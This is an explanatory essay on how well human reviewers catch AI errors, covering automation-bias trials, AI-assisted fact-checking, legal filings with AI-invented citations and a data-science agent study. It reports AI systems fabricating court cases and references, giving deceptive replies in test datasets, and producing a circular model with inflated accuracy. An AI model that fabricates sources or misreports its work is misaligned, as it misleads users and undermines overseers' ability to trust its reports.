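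People's contribution is easy to see in some of the tasks. On household instructions that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. In a set of conversations about insider trading, people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and Sonnet correctly judged two that people called deceptive.

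### What happened when raters saw the AI's suggestions?

The first kind of assistance, called Top-N, showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. To discourage raters from simply taking Sonnet's top-ranked answer, the researchers put the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence in each.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The raters could correct Sonnet on only about 7.1% of all questions, though they made up for most of the loss by doing better where Sonnet was right. The table converts these percentages into counts per 1,000 questions.

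| Out of 1,000 questions | If errors were statistically independent | Unassisted raters | Raters with Top-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 408 | 498 | 546 |
| Only Sonnet right | 245 | 155 | 107 |
| Only raters right | 217 | 127 | 71 |
| Both wrong | 130 | 220 | 276 |

The raters get about 620 questions right in every column, but the overlap between their errors and Sonnet's varies. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap by the excess joint error *C*, the share of questions that both get wrong minus the share expected by chance. If the raters are right on a share *h* of all questions and the AI is wrong on a share *w*, the raters can correct a share *hw* − *C*. For unassisted raters, *C* is 22.0% − 13.0% = 9.0%, so they can correct 21.7% − 9.0% = 12.7% of questions, as given above. With Top-N, *C* rises to about 14.3%, so the raters can correct a smaller share.

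In the second kind of assistance, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater. This was meant to direct raters' effort to where it was most needed. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly looked over its answers and had little to work out for themselves.

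One of the deception questions shows how this can happen. A chatbot had told a user that the user's demographic group was "statistically less likely" to have eating disorders, which presumes that the user is male. When asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. The dataset labels that reply deceptive, and all three unassisted raters judged it deceptive too. Raters assisted by Top-N saw the right answer, but they also saw a tidy rationale for the wrong one, that the chatbot was being truthful, and two of the three chose the wrong one. On this dataset, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time.

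These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the others in skill or care. Each method also used a different model, so we can't tell whether Top-N or Sonnet was responsible for a result. The assistants could not search the web, but the models answering alone could on the factual and cultural questions. On the factual questions Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, and bad suggestions may explain much of that. Still, with both methods, answers were better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. The trials with doctors described below, some of them randomised, make it more credible that the advice itself causes at least part of the change.

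### How does advice change a judgement?

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as a tumour in a scan tagged normal. She makes an error of commission when she adopts a wrong output, such as a diagnosis that the evidence in front of her contradicts. Most of the experiments measure errors of commission, probably because a researcher can easily plant a wrong suggestion and see who follows it.

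One cause is anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. Researchers often measure this pull as the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*), where *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she had adopted it completely.

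In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do so again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on display. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number counted almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. It did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

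The 7% may overstate the harm a little, because people who estimate the same image twice sometimes give a worse answer the second time even without advice. It is also debatable whether the weight given to the AI was a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for advice that is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Anchoring is a problem for review when wrong advice sways reviewers as much as correct advice does.

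An AI's advice can also lead reviewers to look for less evidence. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. In the deception example above, the unassisted raters took between 22 and 50 seconds. Only two of the raters who had seen the AI's candidates had valid timings, and they took 9 and 28 seconds.

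Advice also changes which evidence a person sees. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels were wrong.

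The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups. Because they followed the labels, the physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had almost no one to compare the treated patients with.

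The physicians would have found it hard to disprove the labels. They treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, and with numbers that small, recovery rates can easily differ by ten or fifteen percentage points by chance. A physician who began with reasonable trust in the labels might sensibly have kept some of it.

The mistake in the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, is harder to excuse. This time the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the right answer was 0 for both. They had left about 19 of the 30 other patients untreated and could have noticed that most of them recovered anyway. But it is unclear how much of this mistake comes from the AI, since people often come to believe in a useless remedy when most patients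 recover by themselves.

Fluent text may make wrong advice more convincing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's summary of a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, describes how nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. For laypeople, the explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right (about 13%) and the largest loss when it was wrong (about 21%). The lead author, Orson Xu, thinks that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. The physicians' accuracy held steady overall, but they too deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

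### Trials with doctors

The most striking figures come from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI system. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

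| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the two columns compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so the gap includes any help the radiologists got from the correct suggestions. Giving people ten correct suggestions and then making 30% of the rest wrong is also an unusually effective way to mislead them. The experiment shows how strong automation bias can become, but not how often a radiologist working with a real system would catch its errors.

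A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unassisted readings. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked a normal vessel, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the mark and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study can't rule out a modest effect on very experienced readers, but it shows no sign of an effect as large as the one on inexperienced readers.

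Training in AI use does not remove the problem. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

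That figure is an average over all six cases, though only three had bad advice. If the whole loss fell on those three, it averaged about 28 points per case. Again, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. But because assignment was random, the errors probably caused the difference. The physicians weren't required to look at the recommendations.

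People may defer to other people's advice in much the same way as they defer to an AI's. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, physicians saw chest X-rays with correct or incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a radiologist. Incorrect advice misled them regardless of its supposed source, and physicians who weren't radiologists were more susceptible. If this is right, neither attributing an AI's suggestion to a colleague nor teaching reviewers to distrust machines in particular would make them more careful.

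In these trials, doctors had to make a diagnosis with advice at hand. Reviewing a finished draft is closer to what many organisations now ask of their staff. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each reply before they "sent" it. According to the medical reference service epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%. Although 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

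This was a simulation, and physicians may take more care with real patients. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. That doesn't mean they caught most of the errors, because the system drafted replies to every message, including the many that staff never answered, and a clinician may ignore a draft without having found anything wrong with it.

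The effect of wrong AI advice therefore ranges from very large to undetectable. Experience with the task usually reduces it, and seeing the AI's answer first can increase it. Bengio and colleagues add that the effect also varies with the interface and with how accountable people are for the result. No single percentage describes how much a reviewer's judgement suffers, and an organisation can't assume that a figure from someone else's trial applies to its own reviewers.

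### Isn't it rational to defer to an AI that is usually right?

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time. If they disagree and she has no special reason to trust her own answer, she should expect the AI to be right. On this view, what psychologists call automation bias is often sensible, and it looks foolish in experiments because they include far more AI errors than people would normally encounter.

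The results from Shi and colleagues support part of this. Out of every 1,000 questions, 282 were answered correctly by only Sonnet or only the unassisted people, and Sonnet was right on 155 of those (55%). Someone who knew nothing else about a question would have done best to follow Sonnet every time, which would have raised their accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%. Partial deference can also improve accuracy. On the questions held back for testing, people using iterative subtask delegation scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone and 64.6% for unassisted people.

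A reviewer who always defers to the AI catches none of its errors. Her answers may be as accurate as she can make them, but the organisation has paid for a second opinion and received only the AI's. If deferring is the best policy on every item, the organisation should drop the review and save the money. Review makes sense only if she can sometimes tell that the AI is wrong, and in those cases she must not defer.

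It is therefore rational to defer more where one's own evidence is weaker. People using Top-N did not do this well enough to benefit. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, which added 4.8 points to their overall score, but fell by 16.1 points on those it got wrong, which subtracted 5.6 points.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when some errors do much more harm than others. When people judged detailed household-robot plans without help, they were right about 89.7% of the unsafe ones. That figure fell to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation, while accuracy on safe plans rose. If the review is meant to stop unsafe plans, the assistance made it less effective, even if average accuracy doesn't show this.

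A defender of deference could reply that an independent judgement is useful only if someone knows when to act on it, and this is hard to know. Shi and colleagues tested many routers, which are rules that decide for each question whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Some compared the confidence of the two. Others used the human's answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, or asked a language model to judge from the question alone who would do better. A perfect router would have gained more than ten points over either source. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best router for each combination with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source for every question.

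A few routers, which choose between the AI's answer and an unassisted person's, helped a little. Choosing between Sonnet and people by confidence added 0.9 points on the test questions. But confidence is a poor guide when the AI is consistently wrong. One router measured confidence by how often the AI gave the same answer in five attempts. On unsafe household tasks, it missed 39 corrections that people could have made to Sonnet, because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. Another router chose Gemini's answer on every question, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

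Routing a model's low-confidence answers to a person helps only if the person's judgement adds something to the model's. In one of the insider-trading questions, an agent bought shares after repeated tips and told its manager about the tips, so the dataset counts its report as honest. Sonnet called the report deceptive, but with so little confidence that a router would have sent the question to a person. All three unassisted raters answered correctly, while all three who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers were wrong, and less confident.

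## What evidence does a reviewer need?

A reviewer can judge an AI's answer independently only if she has evidence other than the answer itself. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to update its payroll program for a new tax year. The agent edits some files and reports that the new rates are in place and all tests pass. The manager who has to accept or reject this work could consult several kinds of evidence.

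| Evidence | In this example | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | The request and the old program | Whether the agent did what the company asked and left the rest alone | Whether the request itself was right |
| Outside sources | The tax authority's published rates | Whether the new rates are correct | Whether the program applies them correctly |
| Test results | Payslips with known answers, run through the new program | Whether the program gets those payslips right | Every case that nobody tested |
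| Record of the agent's steps | A log of commands and changed files | Whether the agent really ran the tests, and what else it touched | Whether the result is right |
| The system's own explanation | The agent's message | Nothing by itself, though it may tell her where to look | Whether any of it is true |

The log is better evidence than the message only if other software writes it while the agent works, because a log written by the agent is just a longer account from the same source. Even an accurate log proves only that the steps took place. The agent may have run every test and still have the wrong rates, because the tests may be out of date too.

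The agent's explanation is the weakest evidence, partly because it may not describe how the agent produced the output. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research showing that the reasoning a language model writes out need not reflect what determines its answer. The explanation also comes from the system under review, so it can repeat an error in the output. If the agent misread the tax table, its explanation will probably treat the misread rate as correct.

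Still, an explanation can point to better evidence. If the agent reports that it took the rates from page 4 of the tax authority's guide, the manager can open that page and rely on the guide instead of the agent.

### An experiment with fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's work help people check facts. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The researchers then recruited people through Prolific, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking, and asked them to judge the same sentences.

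They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. For example, it splits "strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" into the claims that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. It finds on one page that an adult needs 40 mg a day and on another that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg, and concludes that the sentence is accurate. Software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the search results.

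The system attempts each sentence 50 times. Software discards the badly formatted attempts, and the most common verdict among the rest becomes the AI's verdict. The share of attempts that agree with it is the AI's confidence. The explanation that people see comes from only the highest-scoring attempt that reached that verdict. It therefore can't fully account for how the system arrived at the verdict, even if it accurately describes that one attempt.

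The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and unassisted individuals on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right on 71.3%. Using the people's vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. Most of the routers that Shi and colleagues tried brought no such gain. Routing helped here because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the low-confidence sentences.

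Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people rate low-confidence sentences, on which people did better than the AI. They used ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the AI's help, and the other nine saw different parts of its output, such as the search results, the selected quotations, the reasoning, the verdicts or the confidence score. One of the nine saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict.

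Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement in any group. A caption in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the paper's breakdown. With only two possible verdicts, anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI verdict was right, so the results also give a catch rate and a false override rate. People who saw only quotations were not shown the AI verdict they were in effect reviewing.

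| What raters saw | Accuracy | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 61.5% | 28.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 64.0% | 20.7% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | about 45% | 14% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.) With the quotations, raters did better where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped them even more where the AI was right, but made them miss many more of its errors. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would see a small gain from showing everything, even though reviewers caught about a quarter fewer of the AI's errors.

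All nine forms of assistance made people slower. Those who saw quotations may have spent the extra time opening the linked pages. But the extra time doesn't explain why they did better, because search results without selected quotations slowed people most and left their accuracy at 68.7%, barely higher than that of people working alone.

The harm from showing reasoning with verdicts is better established than the benefit of showing quotations. The researchers compared nine groups with the unassisted one. Even if no form of assistance worked, there was up to about a one-in-five chance that at least one result would look as strong as the one for quotations. In a further test, they offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate. Raters with quotations were then 72.4% accurate and unassisted raters 68.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Raters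 still followed wrong verdicts when offered the bonus.

To combine assistance with routing, the researchers collected more ratings with the quotations shown. A majority vote of these assisted raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

Some of that gain probably came from practice, because this round readmitted people who had taken part before. In a later wave, practised raters without assistance had an individual accuracy of 74.1% on the 280 sentences, slightly higher than the earlier group's accuracy with quotations. When a majority vote of these practised raters decided those sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. The raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves. Showing them the AI's full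 output, including its confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%.

The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the result slightly overstates how well the routing works. A company that adopted the routing would have to set the threshold on some of its own cases, test it on others, and repeat the test as its reviewers gained experience.

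### When does an explanation help?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. In the paper's main example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, and she has to solve only the mazes where the route fails. Together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does.

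A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze is unsolvable.

Most of the explanations that researchers have tested show which features of a case most influenced the AI. They are less useful than a route through a maze, because the features that influenced an answer may not show whether it is right. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that judges whether a film review is positive. It answers yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. Even if the highlighted words influenced the AI, they can't show whether the whole review is positive. Highlighting works well, however, for the question of where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI answers Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace, the reader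 needs nothing else.

Explanations that show which parts of the input influenced an AI's output can expose a gross mistake. If software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a blemish outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to distrust it. But the patient may have cancer anyway, so the radiologist still has to read the scan from scratch. More often, the software makes its mistake for a reason that looks sensible, and the explanation makes the radiologist more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

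By this argument, an explanation of a single answer need not be faithful, meaning it need not describe how the AI reached the answer. A valid route through the maze proves the answer is right, no matter how the AI found the route. A complete list of a model's numerical weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to someone reviewing one loan application. Faithfulness matters more to engineers who want to know whether the model will work on new cases.

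Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments to support their claim. By their classification, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not outperform both the person and the AI alone. In the remaining three it did, but people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also benefited, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

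The pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were public, and the sorting takes judgement. They count written rationales as verifiable in an experiment on trivia questions but not in one on long documents. Their claim would be better supported if someone classified a new set of explanations before testing them on people.

The fact-checking experiment partly supports Fok and Weld. Quotations, which people could verify, helped, while a verdict with only a confidence score made people miss more errors. But raters who saw the AI's full output could verify the same quotations, and they still caught fewer errors than people who saw no AI output. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a person's willingness to engage with an explanation also matters. If so, reviewers need the chance to verify, but that alone is not enough, and a ready verdict can discourage them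 from taking it.

### Fabricated citations in court

It is easy to check whether a published court decision exists, because anyone can paste its citation into a free database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. The episode became famous, yet by 23 November 2026 the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving material invented by AI, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). People representing themselves account for most of these cases, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

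The number of new cases is falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total large. If models invent fewer cases, fewer will reach the courts even if lawyers check no more carefully than before, so the decline may not reflect better review.

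The figures also don't measure how many fabrications went unnoticed. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

Professional reviewers elsewhere also leave references unchecked. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on papers accepted after peer review in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences. About one in twenty contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service has cited fictitious cases to the High Court more than once. The court called the latest instance "unsatisfactory" but decided it made no difference to the outcome, as Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High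 Court*.

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), a Delaware ruling of 1 July 2026, shows that a reviewer may fail to check a text even after someone has told him where the errors are. A lawyer used generative AI to revise a brief and filed it on 22 January without verifying the result. Five days later, opposing counsel reported that it contained fictitious citations, made-up quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements themselves.

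For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people who manage a company for others nearly always have a financial interest aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real case about the use of company money for personal benefit, but Will found no such principle in it. The lawyer had written to the court insisting that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

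The lawyer blamed the original oversight on a paralegal's review. Will replied that the lawyer could not delegate his duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program. She ordered him to explain under oath why he should escape a penalty, and to supply a timeline showing who had prompted the AI, which tools anyone had used to check the citations, and whether he had read the decisions himself. Such a record can show who failed to check the citations, but it can't correct them.

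The lawyer had both knowledge and authority. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. He left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal and did not recheck them. The court later ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm. He could have opened the evidence in a few clicks, but reading it would have taken time. Naito cites research on patent examiners which found that when a promotion reduced the hours they had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were of lower average validity.

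### Three questions about a citation

A reviewer needs to know whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the writer left out evidence against the claim. The Delaware lawyer's defence that his cases were real answered only the first question. Each question takes much more work to answer than the one before.

Software can check whether a cited source exists. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a tool that compares citations with the more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. No collection is complete, so a flagged citation may still be genuine, but the reviewer has only a short list to look up herself.

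A reviewer has to read a case to find out whether it supports the claim. Hicks recommends reading it carefully and points out that the lookup tool is no substitute. In Leiske, only someone who opened *Perconti* and understood it could have found the mistake. Even an accurate quotation may not show that the case supports the claim, because the judge may be describing an argument in order to reject it.

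Evidence that the writer left out is the hardest to find, like the allergy missing from the summary of hospital records. A reviewer checking a legal brief can use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, to learn whether a court has overturned a case the brief cites. But if the brief omits a contrary decision, she has to research the question herself to find it.

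Even an opponent with a strong reason to look for errors can't be relied on to find them all. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight instances of misquoted, irrelevant or unsupportive authorities in one motion to dismiss. The court deliberately waited to see how opposing counsel would respond, and counsel flagged one quotation.

As models improve, more of their remaining errors will probably be claims that their sources don't support and important material left out. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A reviewer who is used to looking for fake cases would approve such a brief.

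### When the AI chooses the evidence

The same three questions apply to the fact-checking assistant. Its software guaranteed that each quotation came from a real web page, but an on-screen notice warned raters that the quotation might still be untrustworthy, irrelevant or insufficient. Raters had to read each quotation to judge its relevance, and they couldn't tell from the quotations alone what the AI had left out.

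The AI's choice of quotations was also tied to its verdict. The quotations shown to raters came from an attempt that had reached the majority verdict, and the formatting rules required the AI's reasoning to cite every selected quotation. If the AI had overlooked, in that attempt, a good source that contradicted its verdict, the selected quotations would not have included it. Hiding the verdict therefore reduced the raters' dependence on the AI but did not eliminate it.

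This remaining dependence did no measurable harm on the sentences the AI got wrong, where raters with quotations did about as well as those without. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may often have found sound evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The raters could also search the web. Neither safeguard would help much if an AI had a motive to mislead, or if the question were so specialised that the reviewer wouldn't know what to search for.

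Giving the reviewer all the evidence avoids relying on the AI's selection but loses much of the benefit of that selection. The full search results did not improve accuracy unless the AI also picked out the relevant quotations. Another possible remedy is to show the best case for each verdict. The group that saw two opposing arguments did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was only 64.9%, no better than that of people working alone. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides, so a better version might work better.

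Fok and Weld propose a more concise way to present alternatives. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest one. If it draws only the route to that exit, a person can confirm that the route is valid but not that the exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that seeing the shortest route to each exit would help her. They haven't tested this, and she would still have to trust the AI to find the shortest routes. In other tasks, she may not know how many alternatives there are.

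Reviewers may need to verify reassuring evidence most carefully. Liu and Gao asked AI models to review program code for security flaws and gave them notes written in the style of an automatic analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely stated that an existing check was missing. The models could have tested either claim against the code. The false assurances lowered their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

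People may not behave like these models, but they have the same reason to investigate a warning and leave a reassurance unchecked. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. In another test, the notes were checked against the code one by one in a separate step, and the model was then shown which had failed. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was smaller and may have been due to chance. A human reviewer could do something similar by opening the source behind each reassuring statement before reading the AI's whole case.

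## How much must a reviewer know about the subject, and can that knowledge last?

Opening the source behind a claim helps a reviewer only if she knows what she should find there. Suppose an AI system builds a model that predicts which employees will resign and reports that the model is right more than 90% of the time. A newcomer may be pleased, but an experienced data scientist will be suspicious, because people resign for many reasons that don't show up in records of their meetings and email. She expects a much lower figure and knows to look for the mistake in how the system decided which employees had left. She may also notice that the data don't record who left at all, so the system must have made that part up.

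She could hardly do all this without having built some models herself, but she doesn't need to build them as fast as the system does.

### A model that predicted its own assumptions

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave this task to 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The task came from a take-home test for data science job applicants. Each participant had 30 minutes and used the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the instructions, the data didn't show who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute.

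An agent given only the instructions does the task badly. It might label employees as leavers if they work long evenings and attend few meetings, then train a model to predict that label from evening work and meetings. Data scientists call this error label leakage. The model's accuracy is about 90% or higher because it reproduces the agent's own rule, so the result doesn't show anything about real resignations.

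Of the fifteen participants who got as far as training a model, eleven submitted a circular one without noticing. Only two people in the study recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

The researchers measured expertise with a questionnaire on seven data-science skills and classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices. The experts included two product managers and a software engineer. After the task, the researchers asked participants what kind of model they had built, how they had constructed the label, which inputs the model used, whether the data contained a real record of departures, and whether the model was circular. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain the model's inputs, compared with one of ten novices.

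Yet three of the eight experts scored zero. They had the knowledge to do better, as did the very experienced radiologists who followed wrong suggestions, but they had left most of the work to the agent. One divided it among three subagents, looked at none of their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could use his knowledge of data science to review the resulting notebook.

Diligent checking also failed when participants didn't know the subject. One designer read through the agent's output but admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Her notebook scored 38% for validity, a measure of whether the analysis was sound. Two participants had agents check the work and submitted complete notebooks, but neither discovered that the model was circular.

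Understanding also took time. Participants who understood their work well had completed 30% of the required notebook on average, compared with 76% for the others. A manager who judged people by how much they finished would have ranked two novice designers near the top because they handed in everything the instructions asked for, but both scored zero on understanding.

### Errors in the text and errors in the data

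Participants then did two review tasks without AI. They improved a plan and criticised a finished notebook for a different analysis, of which employees used Copilot and whether using it was related to how much they collaborated. The researchers had planted eight errors. Five were visible in the wording of both the plan and the notebook. The other three appeared only in the notebook, and finding them required comparing its claims with its code or results.

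| Seeded error | Caught in either task (of 20 people) | Caught in the notebook (of 20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Drops everyone who never used Copilot, though the analysis needs them for comparison | 14 | 5 |
| Measures use of Copilot in only one way | 12 | 8 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 12 | 9 |
| Presents correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 | 4 |
| Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
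| Chart's scale makes three near-zero correlations look very different | 3 | 3 |
| Code doesn't do what the text beside it claims | 0 | 0 |
| Write-up never states that the correlations were almost zero | 0 | 0 |

On average, participants caught 51% of the errors visible in the text and 5% of those that required checking. The comparison is a little unfair, because they had two chances to catch the first kind. In the notebook alone, they caught 28% and 5%, though some may not have repeated a criticism they had already made of the plan.

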